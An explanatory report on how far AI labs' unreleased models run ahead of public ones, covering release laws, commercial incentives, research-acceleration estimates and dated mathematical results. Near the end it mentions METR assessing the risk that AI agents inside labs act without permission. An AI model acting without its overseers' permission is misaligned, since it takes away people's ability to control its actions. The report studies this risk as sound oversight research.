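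AI Futures Notes lists several laws that could delay a model's public release without delaying its use inside the lab, an outcome it argues against. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must by default notify regulators, evaluate the model and reduce its risks in order to offer it in the EU. California's SB 53 applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Before publicly deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, they must publish a report on its catastrophic risks and how they tested the model. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. Some disclosure duties also cover internal models, but they do not in themselves stop staff from using those models.

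| Rule or measure | What triggers it | Effect on use inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, as outlined in the order | A planned release to trusted partners | None |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | A planned public launch | None known |
| EU AI Act, as AI Futures Notes describes it | Offering the model in the EU | Little direct effect |
| SB 53 and RAISE risk reports | Public deployment | None |
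| Data protection law | Handling personal data, including in training | Can restrict training, though GovAI measured only release dates |
| Export controls of 12 June | Access by any foreign national | Barred foreign staff from two models |

A rule that applies only at release widens the capability gap if it delays release. At the recent rate of progress, a 30-day delay adds about 1.2 ECI points to the gap. If a rule delays first internal use and public release equally, the lag between them stays the same. AI Futures Notes raises a similar concern about proposals to make labs pay for substantial harm. Internal use rarely harms outsiders directly, so a lab could reduce its liability by releasing a model later while its staff kept using it.

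Many release rules may add little time, however. A lab can write a risk report while it finishes its tests, and it controls when the report is ready. Government approval is harder to plan for, especially when nobody has published the criteria. Of the US measures in the table, only the request to OpenAI and the export controls have a documented delay for the public. In both cases, the lab had to wait for officials rather than complete a known list of tasks. AI Futures Notes is far from confident that the laws it lists do more harm than good.

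The export controls also show that a rule can restrict a lab's own staff and still widen the gap between internal and public access. The order did not bar American staff, while the public had no access to Fable 5 at all. In late June some Anthropic employees still could not use the company's best models, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Lutnick's letter ended that restriction; Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it as covering deemed exports too. According to AI Futures Notes, the order may have delayed internal deployment but not development. Rozenshtein was more concerned about research, since a bar on foreign staff could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

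## Why labs release early and why they keep models for themselves

Safety problems and government orders account for only part of the time a model spends inside a lab. Money and competition also give labs reasons both to release a model sooner and to hold it back. A lab can't earn money from customers until it gives them access to a model, but a model that can help with AI research is also valuable to the lab's own staff, especially if rivals can't use it.

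### Pressure to release

Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and the model earns nothing from customers until the lab releases it. A startup founder interviewed for Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thinks people overrate the chance that labs will keep their best models secret, because labs need to raise another $20 billion from investors every year and have to show growing revenue to do so.

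Competition also pushes labs to release early. If a competitor releases an equally good model first, customers have little reason to switch to the one the lab was holding. In the Redwood Research post on inside information, Buck and Anders name competition as the main reason labs now release models soon after testing them. They expect this pressure to weaken if one company pulls ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its research.

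A model also loses value as it ages. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. If the price of that level of ability fell steadily, it was multiplied every three months by:

10^(−3/15) ≈ 0.63

A lab that held a GPT-4-class model for three months would have had to sell it for about 37% less, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate. The loss comes from rivals, who keep improving while the lab waits, so it should be smaller for a model with no close competitor. Waiting does not necessarily shorten a model's time on sale, because a lab that delays every model equally also delays each successor.

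It is harder to tell whether recruitment favors releasing a model or keeping it internal. A strong public model shows outside researchers what a lab can do, but a strong unreleased one may also attract them, because they have to join the lab to use it. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what the company's researchers said they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. People who value these tools that highly might well choose an employer for its internal models.

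### Reasons to keep a model inside

Staff can often do more with a model than customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a company can run a model internally with fewer safeguards, connect it to private code and let it launch training runs. These are good reasons to use a model internally, but not to withhold it. A lab can do research with a model while selling it, so it benefits from withholding the model only if customers' access leaves it worse off in some way.

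One such cost is computing power. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents that would have cost a customer $2,400 a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If OpenAI was short of chips and had customers waiting, these figures roughly measure the revenue it gave up. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 per researcher. A former frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If this guess is even roughly right, a lab with too few chips would do better to use them for its own research.

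Public access can also help rivals. A competitor can use a public model to speed up its own research, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that labs will have more reason to keep models internal as those models get better at research. A competitor can also distil the model by training its own on the output. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes much of the rapid progress of open-source and Chinese developers to training on text generated by GPT-4. Before GPT-4's release, only OpenAI could produce training data of that quality.

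A lab can protect itself without withholding a model completely. Anthropic, for example, screens Fable 5's traffic for attempts to distil it. But competitors benefit even from knowing that an unreleased model exists and how it scores. When OpenAI published measurements of its pretraining progress in late November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi thanked the company for publishing the measurements anyway.

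### Claude 3.5 Opus, a model Anthropic never sold

A lab can also use a large, expensive model to train a cheaper one and sell only the cheaper one. Claude 3.5 Opus is the best-known reported case. Many people expected a new Opus, the largest of Anthropic's three model sizes, in autumn 2024. On 22 October Anthropic instead released an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its mid-sized model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying on 11 November that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus". Anthropic's next Opus was Opus 4, released in May 2025.

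Two days after Amodei's remark, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous version, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. In the same story, quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Bloomberg reported that the release timetable had slipped.

Patel and colleagues gave a different explanation in December. They wrote that the model had performed well and improved with scale as expected, but that Anthropic had found a better use for it than selling it. In their account, Anthropic used 3.5 Opus to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by a model) and as a reward model, which scores another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They wrote that both, along with data from users, improved Sonnet while it still cost about the same to run.

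The economics are plausible. Suppose Opus takes five times as much computing power per token as Sonnet, and training Sonnet on Opus's outputs closes four-fifths of the quality gap between them. By serving Sonnet instead of Opus, Anthropic could produce five times as many tokens on the same chips, at nearly Opus's quality. Few customers would then pay five times as much to close the rest of the gap.

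Amodei seemed to deny the story in January 2025, when he wrote that, despite some rumours, Anthropic had not used any bigger or costlier model in training 3.5 Sonnet. The training dates he gave fit the June 2024 version of Sonnet better than the October one. Patel and colleagues were writing about the October version, so both statements could be true if Amodei meant the June one. But the rumours he mentioned were presumably about the October version, since people had linked that version to Opus.

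| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic planned a Claude 3.5 Opus | Amodei | Good: he said so publicly |
| Anthropic finished training it | Bloomberg; Patel and colleagues | Fair: two reports, no confirmation from Anthropic |
| The model was disappointing for its cost | Bloomberg | Patel and colleagues disagree about its performance |
| Anthropic used it to improve the October Sonnet | Patel and colleagues | Weak: one report, which Amodei may have denied |
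| OpenAI was privately using GPT-5 in the same way | The Algorithmic Bridge | None: the writer called it "pure speculation" |

Many later retellings add no evidence. For example, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats SemiAnalysis's account of Opus as a teacher. If that account is right, Claude 3.5 Opus has no release lag of its own, but some of its ability reached the public through Sonnet in October 2024. How long Anthropic had that ability before then is unknown, because neither report gives the date training ended.

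### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues asked researchers in August and September 2025 whether labs would release models that could meaningfully help to develop frontier AI. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25: seven from frontier labs, four who had left one, nine academics, three from other companies and two from nonprofits. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer to this question, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for instance that it would depend on the company.

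| Reason labs would keep the models | Interviews | Reason labs would release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, and preventing others from copying the ability | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Outside customers' specialised uses | 4 |
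| | | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

The counts are the number of interviews in which each reason came up, not the number of people who found it decisive. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews, but only four people expected public release, so most of those who raised it did not think it would be enough to make labs release their models. One frontier-lab researcher thought labs would gain more by trading with the rest of the world, because labs know so little about fields other than AI.

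The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the study's percentages. Only 14% of the people invited took part, and 10 of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the interviews into the categories internal, mixed and public. In their abstract, they report that 17 of the 25 expected labs to increasingly reserve such models for internal use, which is more than the breakdown in the main text shows.

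Events since then fit the mixed answers best. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold models that do a meaningful part of the labs' own research. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than anything the public had seen by early November. In 2025, one PhD student had predicted something close to this, saying that labs would keep a large model internal and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

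The prediction about governments has been less accurate. In seven interviews, the possibility came up that officials would stop labs from keeping research-capable AI to themselves. When the US government intervened in June 2026, it instead took Fable 5 away from the public, while Anthropic's American staff could still use it.

### A fixed lag when progress doubles

The most direct argument that the capability gap will grow is that faster progress would widen it even if labs didn't change how they release models. If AI-assisted research doubles the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lag would mean a gap of 7 points instead of 3.5.

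The gap does not double overnight, and outsiders cannot see it growing at first. Suppose a lab's models improve by r points a year and the lab releases each one L years after finishing it, so that the gap is r × L. Then the lab's pace doubles. For the next L years, the public keeps receiving models from the slower period. After s years, where s is no larger than L, the lab has gained 2r × s points and the public r × s, so:

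gap = r × L + r × s

If r is 14 points a year and L is a quarter of a year, the gap is 3.5 points when the speed-up begins, 5.25 after six weeks, and 7 after three months, where it stays. Public scores keep rising at the old rate during those three months. Epoch AI proposes looking for an acceleration in capability scores to detect AI that is automating AI research. An index of public models alone would show that acceleration at least three months late, and probably later, because the scores are noisy.

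The argument assumes that the lag stays the same in months. If a lab also used its AI to halve the time spent testing and fixing models, the lag would be six weeks and the gap would return to 3.5 points. That is possible for some of the work, such as writing evaluation software, but faster research doesn't shorten a test that has to run for a week or a 30-day government review. The lag could even grow if faster research gave one lab a secure lead, and so less reason to release. Buck and Anders think outsiders would then learn least about the models when that information mattered most.

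### Whether research is speeding up

According to OpenAI, the share of tasks its AI agents completed without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

These percentages do not translate directly into faster research. If AI did a share *a* of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, or 1.85 times with *a* at 46%. But 46% is the success rate on tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all research. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. It wrote in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026)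 that overall progress probably would not keep pace with such measures, because the work AI does worst becomes the new bottleneck, and computing power can become one too. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their work.

OpenAI's capability scores suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14, but the two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI noted that its models score higher on its own version. People also still supply most of the main ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans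 with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining specialists had worked out ideas with the coding agent Codex.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By the same formula, completing 26% of the work instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

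The strongest evidence of a larger effect comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and that without this contribution Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

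Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, Anthropic staff's average estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

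Part of the acceleration is visible only inside the lab. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A fixed lag would produce this pattern in the first months of a speed-up.

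By contrast, Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview covered by The News International (November 2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Google's pace may have changed between the two reports, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting any useful help from AI as self-improvement. The steady index is better evidence than his remark, at least for the period up to October.

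| Rate of progress | Points a year | Value of a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend for all labs since September 2024 | 14 | 3.5 points |
| OpenAI's trend since August 2025, on its own version of the index | 16.4 | 4.1 points |
| 1.9 times Epoch AI's rate, to illustrate METR's estimate for Anthropic | 26.6 | 6.7 points (5.3–9.8) |

The last row is only an illustration, since Anthropic's earlier rate on its own index may not have been 14 points a year. The evidence supports a wider gap at Anthropic for any given lag, but not yet a doubling across the industry.

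### The lag in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combines these incentives in a fictional lab called OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that roughly triples the speed of its algorithmic research. It tells outsiders that the model is too dangerous to release, but mainly wants to use it internally. By March it has the stronger Agent-3. It releases nothing comparable until July, when rivals' public models are approaching the level it had reached in January. It then sells Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much. The public learns about the next model, Agent-4, from a leaked memo in October.

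The four-month lag between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini is shorter than GPT-4's seven months, but it matters more because OpenBrain's algorithmic research is running at about four times its normal speed. The lab makes about 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. Officials and voters are therefore responding to products that are only a few months old but far behind what the lab is using.

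People disagree about how closely reality is following the scenario. After METR's report, thezvi judged that research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. The two were measuring different things, research speed and task length, and agents that still fail at long tasks can speed up research by doing many short ones. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, the lab with the strongest evidence of acceleration, because it had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

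## Mathematical results as dated evidence of unreleased capability

Outsiders can rarely run an unreleased model, but they can check a proof it wrote. If a lab announces that such a model has solved an open problem, the model had that ability by the announcement date. The lag for that ability ends when a public model can do comparable work. This method gives dates even when a lab has disclosed nothing about pretraining or internal deployment.

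Let I be the day the internal model could first solve the problem, A the day of the announcement, P the day a public model could first do comparable work, and D the day somebody shows that it can. The true lag is P − I, but outsiders see only D − A:

observed lag = true lag + (D − P) − (A − I)

Labs spend time checking and writing up a proof before announcing it, which makes the observed lag too short. The observed lag becomes too long if nobody tries a public model on a comparable problem for a while after its release. For example, if a lab announces a result two months after its model could first have produced it, and someone demonstrates the ability in a public model one month after that model's release, the two delays together make the observed lag one month too short.

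A solved problem also gives only a lower bound on the capability of the lab's model, which may be able to solve harder ones. Readers cannot tell from the proof how much it cost to produce or how often the same model fails.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires written proofs. Google announced a gold-medal result two days later. The Decoder reported that Alexander Wei, who led the small team behind OpenAI's model, said the company had no plans to release it or anything similar in the coming months. GPT-5 was due soon but was unrelated to the experimental model. That August, AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI was selling GPT-5 but had not released a model with stronger mathematical skills.

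It is unclear when OpenAI's lag ended. One of its researchers, Jerry Tworek, later promised a "much better version" of the Olympiad model rather than the model itself, according to The Decoder. The lag had probably ended by April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. That model scored about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, The Decoder reported. This puts the lag at nine months or less, though FrontierMath scores are based on final answers, while Olympiad graders judge proofs.

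Google released a version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August 2025. This version was faster than the one used for the contest but reached only bronze-medal level in Google's own tests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, and reported a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. The problems and their solutions had been online for most of that time, so DeepSeek's test was less demanding than a live contest.

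### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

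GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were on sale that day. Nobody appears to have published a clean reproduction with a public model since, and one would now be hard to obtain because some models have training data from as late as June 2026, after the proof came out.

Anthropic soon reported that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, separate copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their ideas, and further copies continued from the summary. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the company may have had the ability up to 85 days before OpenAI's announcement without knowing it. However, Anthropic's task was easier than OpenAI's because it already knew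 that an AI could solve the problem and that the answer was a disproof.

Work on a different problem gives a better end date. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. Alpöge credited Claude Fable 5, a public model. Because the conjecture is so well known, the counterexample seems at least comparable to the unit distance result, which OpenAI had announced 60 days earlier. The ability may have been public since Fable 5 launched on 9 June, 20 days after OpenAI's announcement. It is unclear how much Alpöge guided the model.

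It is also unclear whether OpenAI's unit distance model from May was an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not trained the unit distance model specifically for mathematics. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, identifies it as the long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused and had partly restored by July. When OpenAI published ten further results on 1 August, it credited them to Astra but called the unit distance model only "an unreleased model".

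Even if they were separate, OpenAI had itself released a model with this level of ability by 4 September, when Astra reached paying subscribers, 107 days after the May announcement. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, considered the August results more significant than the unit distance counterexample, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

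### Navier–Stokes and later results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

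OpenAI described the model it used for the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had reached its first customers on 3 September. The new model finished the proof on 5 September. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, four days before work on the proof began. That date probably marks the start of a later training stage, since four days is hardly enough time to pretrain a frontier model.

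The proof took 88 hours and around 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's staff gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that called for a proof, and other groups the versions that called for a disproof. A group of nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

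Public models had helped with closely related work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had spent almost a year on the subject with Alpöge. They used Claude and Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They showed that the Euler equations can break down under an external force. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler solution did not. This suggests that experts with public tools were not as far behind as the announcement alone implies. But Alpöge may also have had access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so the work does not reliably show what the public could do.

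On 6 October OpenAI published many more results from the same internal model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems attempted. If each family represents one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%, but a family could cover several problems or only part of one. Days earlier, Meta reported that mathematicians had solved five open problems with help from its public Muse Spark model, using an ordinary chat window.

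OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model behind these results. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but it is unclear whether this is the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the best model in the world for scientists and reports that it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work. That gain does not show that it could produce a Navier–Stokes proof.

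Anthropic also had unreleased models doing mathematics. By early September, a research version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A proof found with AI followed in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

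On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reported that an internal model had found the argument and that a formal version had passed computer checks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were already public, but it is not known whether either could have found the argument.

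| Result | Announced | Among the models on sale | Evidence of comparable public ability | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, OpenAI | 19 July 2025 | o3 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 131 days |
| Unit distance, OpenAI | 20 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Jacobian counterexample with Claude Fable 5, 19 July | 60 days |
| Ten results, OpenAI | 1 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra on sale, 4 September | 34 days |
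| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November, if it is the same model | 70 days, or still open |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI | 6 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | As for Navier–Stokes | 42 days, or still open |
| Invariant subspace, Anthropic | 2 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | None by 5 December | Still open |

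The lags in the table do not form a trend. The problems differ in difficulty, and the end dates rest on different kinds of evidence.

### FrontierMath Erdős

A fairer comparison gives several models the same open problems under the same conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open Erdős problems. He included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human guidance or internet access. The attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

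A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI published the scores on 1 September, three days before Astra reached ordinary subscribers, so they roughly measure what the public had that month. In August, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how far Astra was ahead of Fable and Sol in mathematics, a question these scores partly answer.

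Two successes against none would be weak evidence by itself. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's further attempts with Astra make the difference more convincing.

| Problem | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47–$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154–$249 |
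| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both. On these two problems, at least, Astra had an ability that the models already on sale probably lacked. It solved five of the 68 conjectures in all. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no results.

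Because the benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a score of zero does not rule out mathematical discovery. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance disproof as an example. The written proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mostly to rebuild an established result missing from Lean's library. A model could find an argument like that and run out of money while formalising it. Alpöge found the Jacobian counterexample using Fable 5, which scored 0% on this benchmark.

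The same 68 conjectures also allow a rough comparison with OpenAI's unreleased model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of them had solutions from any source by 29 October, many from OpenAI's October release. Published solutions from OpenAI's internal model therefore covered at most 25% of the set, compared with 7% for Astra across all of Epoch AI's attempts. The internal model was probably stronger, but OpenAI did not have to follow the benchmark's rules on budget, repeated attempts or human help.

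### How announcements distort the lag

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark partly because lab announcements are poor evidence of general ability. Several of their warnings about such announcements come from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. One is about reporting bias, since labs announce successes but seldom failures. This can create an apparent lag between two equally good models. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of solving any given open problem. A lab that tries its model on 400 problems has an 87% chance of solving at least one. Outsiders who try the public model on 20 problems have a 90% chance of solving none, and would then wrongly conclude that the lab's model was better.

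Outsiders now make many attempts, though nobody counts them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. A public model may therefore match an internal one without anyone announcing it, which would make the observed lag longer than the real one.

Some projects disclose what they attempted. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions chosen by outside mathematicians (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Google DeepMind's formal proof system resolved nine of 353 Erdős problem statements, or 2.5%. For the unit distance result, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that it had tried "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged in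 August that Astra had failed on other major problems, but Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many.

When costs are undisclosed, a difference in spending can look like a difference between models. The tokens used to find the ten August results would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices were about twice as high, which brings the cost to roughly $400 per result. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on Astra to solve five problems, or more than $44,000 each. Harder problems and the Lean requirement may account for much of that hundredfold difference, but OpenAI's figure also appears to leave out the cost of the problems Astra failed to solve.

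Navier–Stokes was at the other extreme. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems OpenAI tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes alone used 130 billion, worth $6.5 million. Few customers would spend that much on one problem, so nobody knows what Astra could have done with the same budget. Cost is a less likely explanation for most of the October results, which on average took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A subscriber could afford that, but couldn't use the same model. The average covers only the results OpenAI published. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 families.

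Human help can make estimates of the lag too long or too short. OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes work, and they began it after a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems gave them reason to think it was worth trying. Comparing their result with that of a public model working alone would overstate the lag. Counting the Jacobian counterexample as the end of the unit distance lag could understate it, if Alpöge supplied ideas that the model could not have found. Tao has complained that companies rarely disclose failed approaches, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Those records would help outsiders judge how much of the search people had directed.

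A model may also have seen part of the answer. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It had found published solutions that Bloom's website had missed, so dating a new ability from that claim would have started the lag too early. The lag can also be ended too early, because once a lab publishes a proof, a later public model can reproduce it from training data before it is able to find such a result itself.

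## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

A proof shows that an unreleased model can do at least one hard thing. Measuring the overall capability gap requires testing both internal and public models on a wide range of tasks. Few outsiders have had that access, so the estimates from spring 2026 are mostly informed guesses. They suggest that public models were about three months behind, with a plausible range of two to five months. Evidence from Anthropic that autumn suggests a delay of at least three months, at a time when each month brought more progress.

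### METR's access to internal models

METR came closest to a direct comparison. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about the models' capabilities and the pace of progress. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the purpose was to assess the risk that AI agents inside the labs would act without permission. METR also drew on its own tests of public models.

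The executive summary of METR's report gives no figure for the difference between unreleased and public models. METR tried to avoid inviting capability comparisons between companies, and it let each company remove or anonymise non-public details about itself. Both choices would make it hard to publish how many months one lab's internal model was ahead of its public one.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that the internal agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Examples are rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at predicting what an adversary would do.

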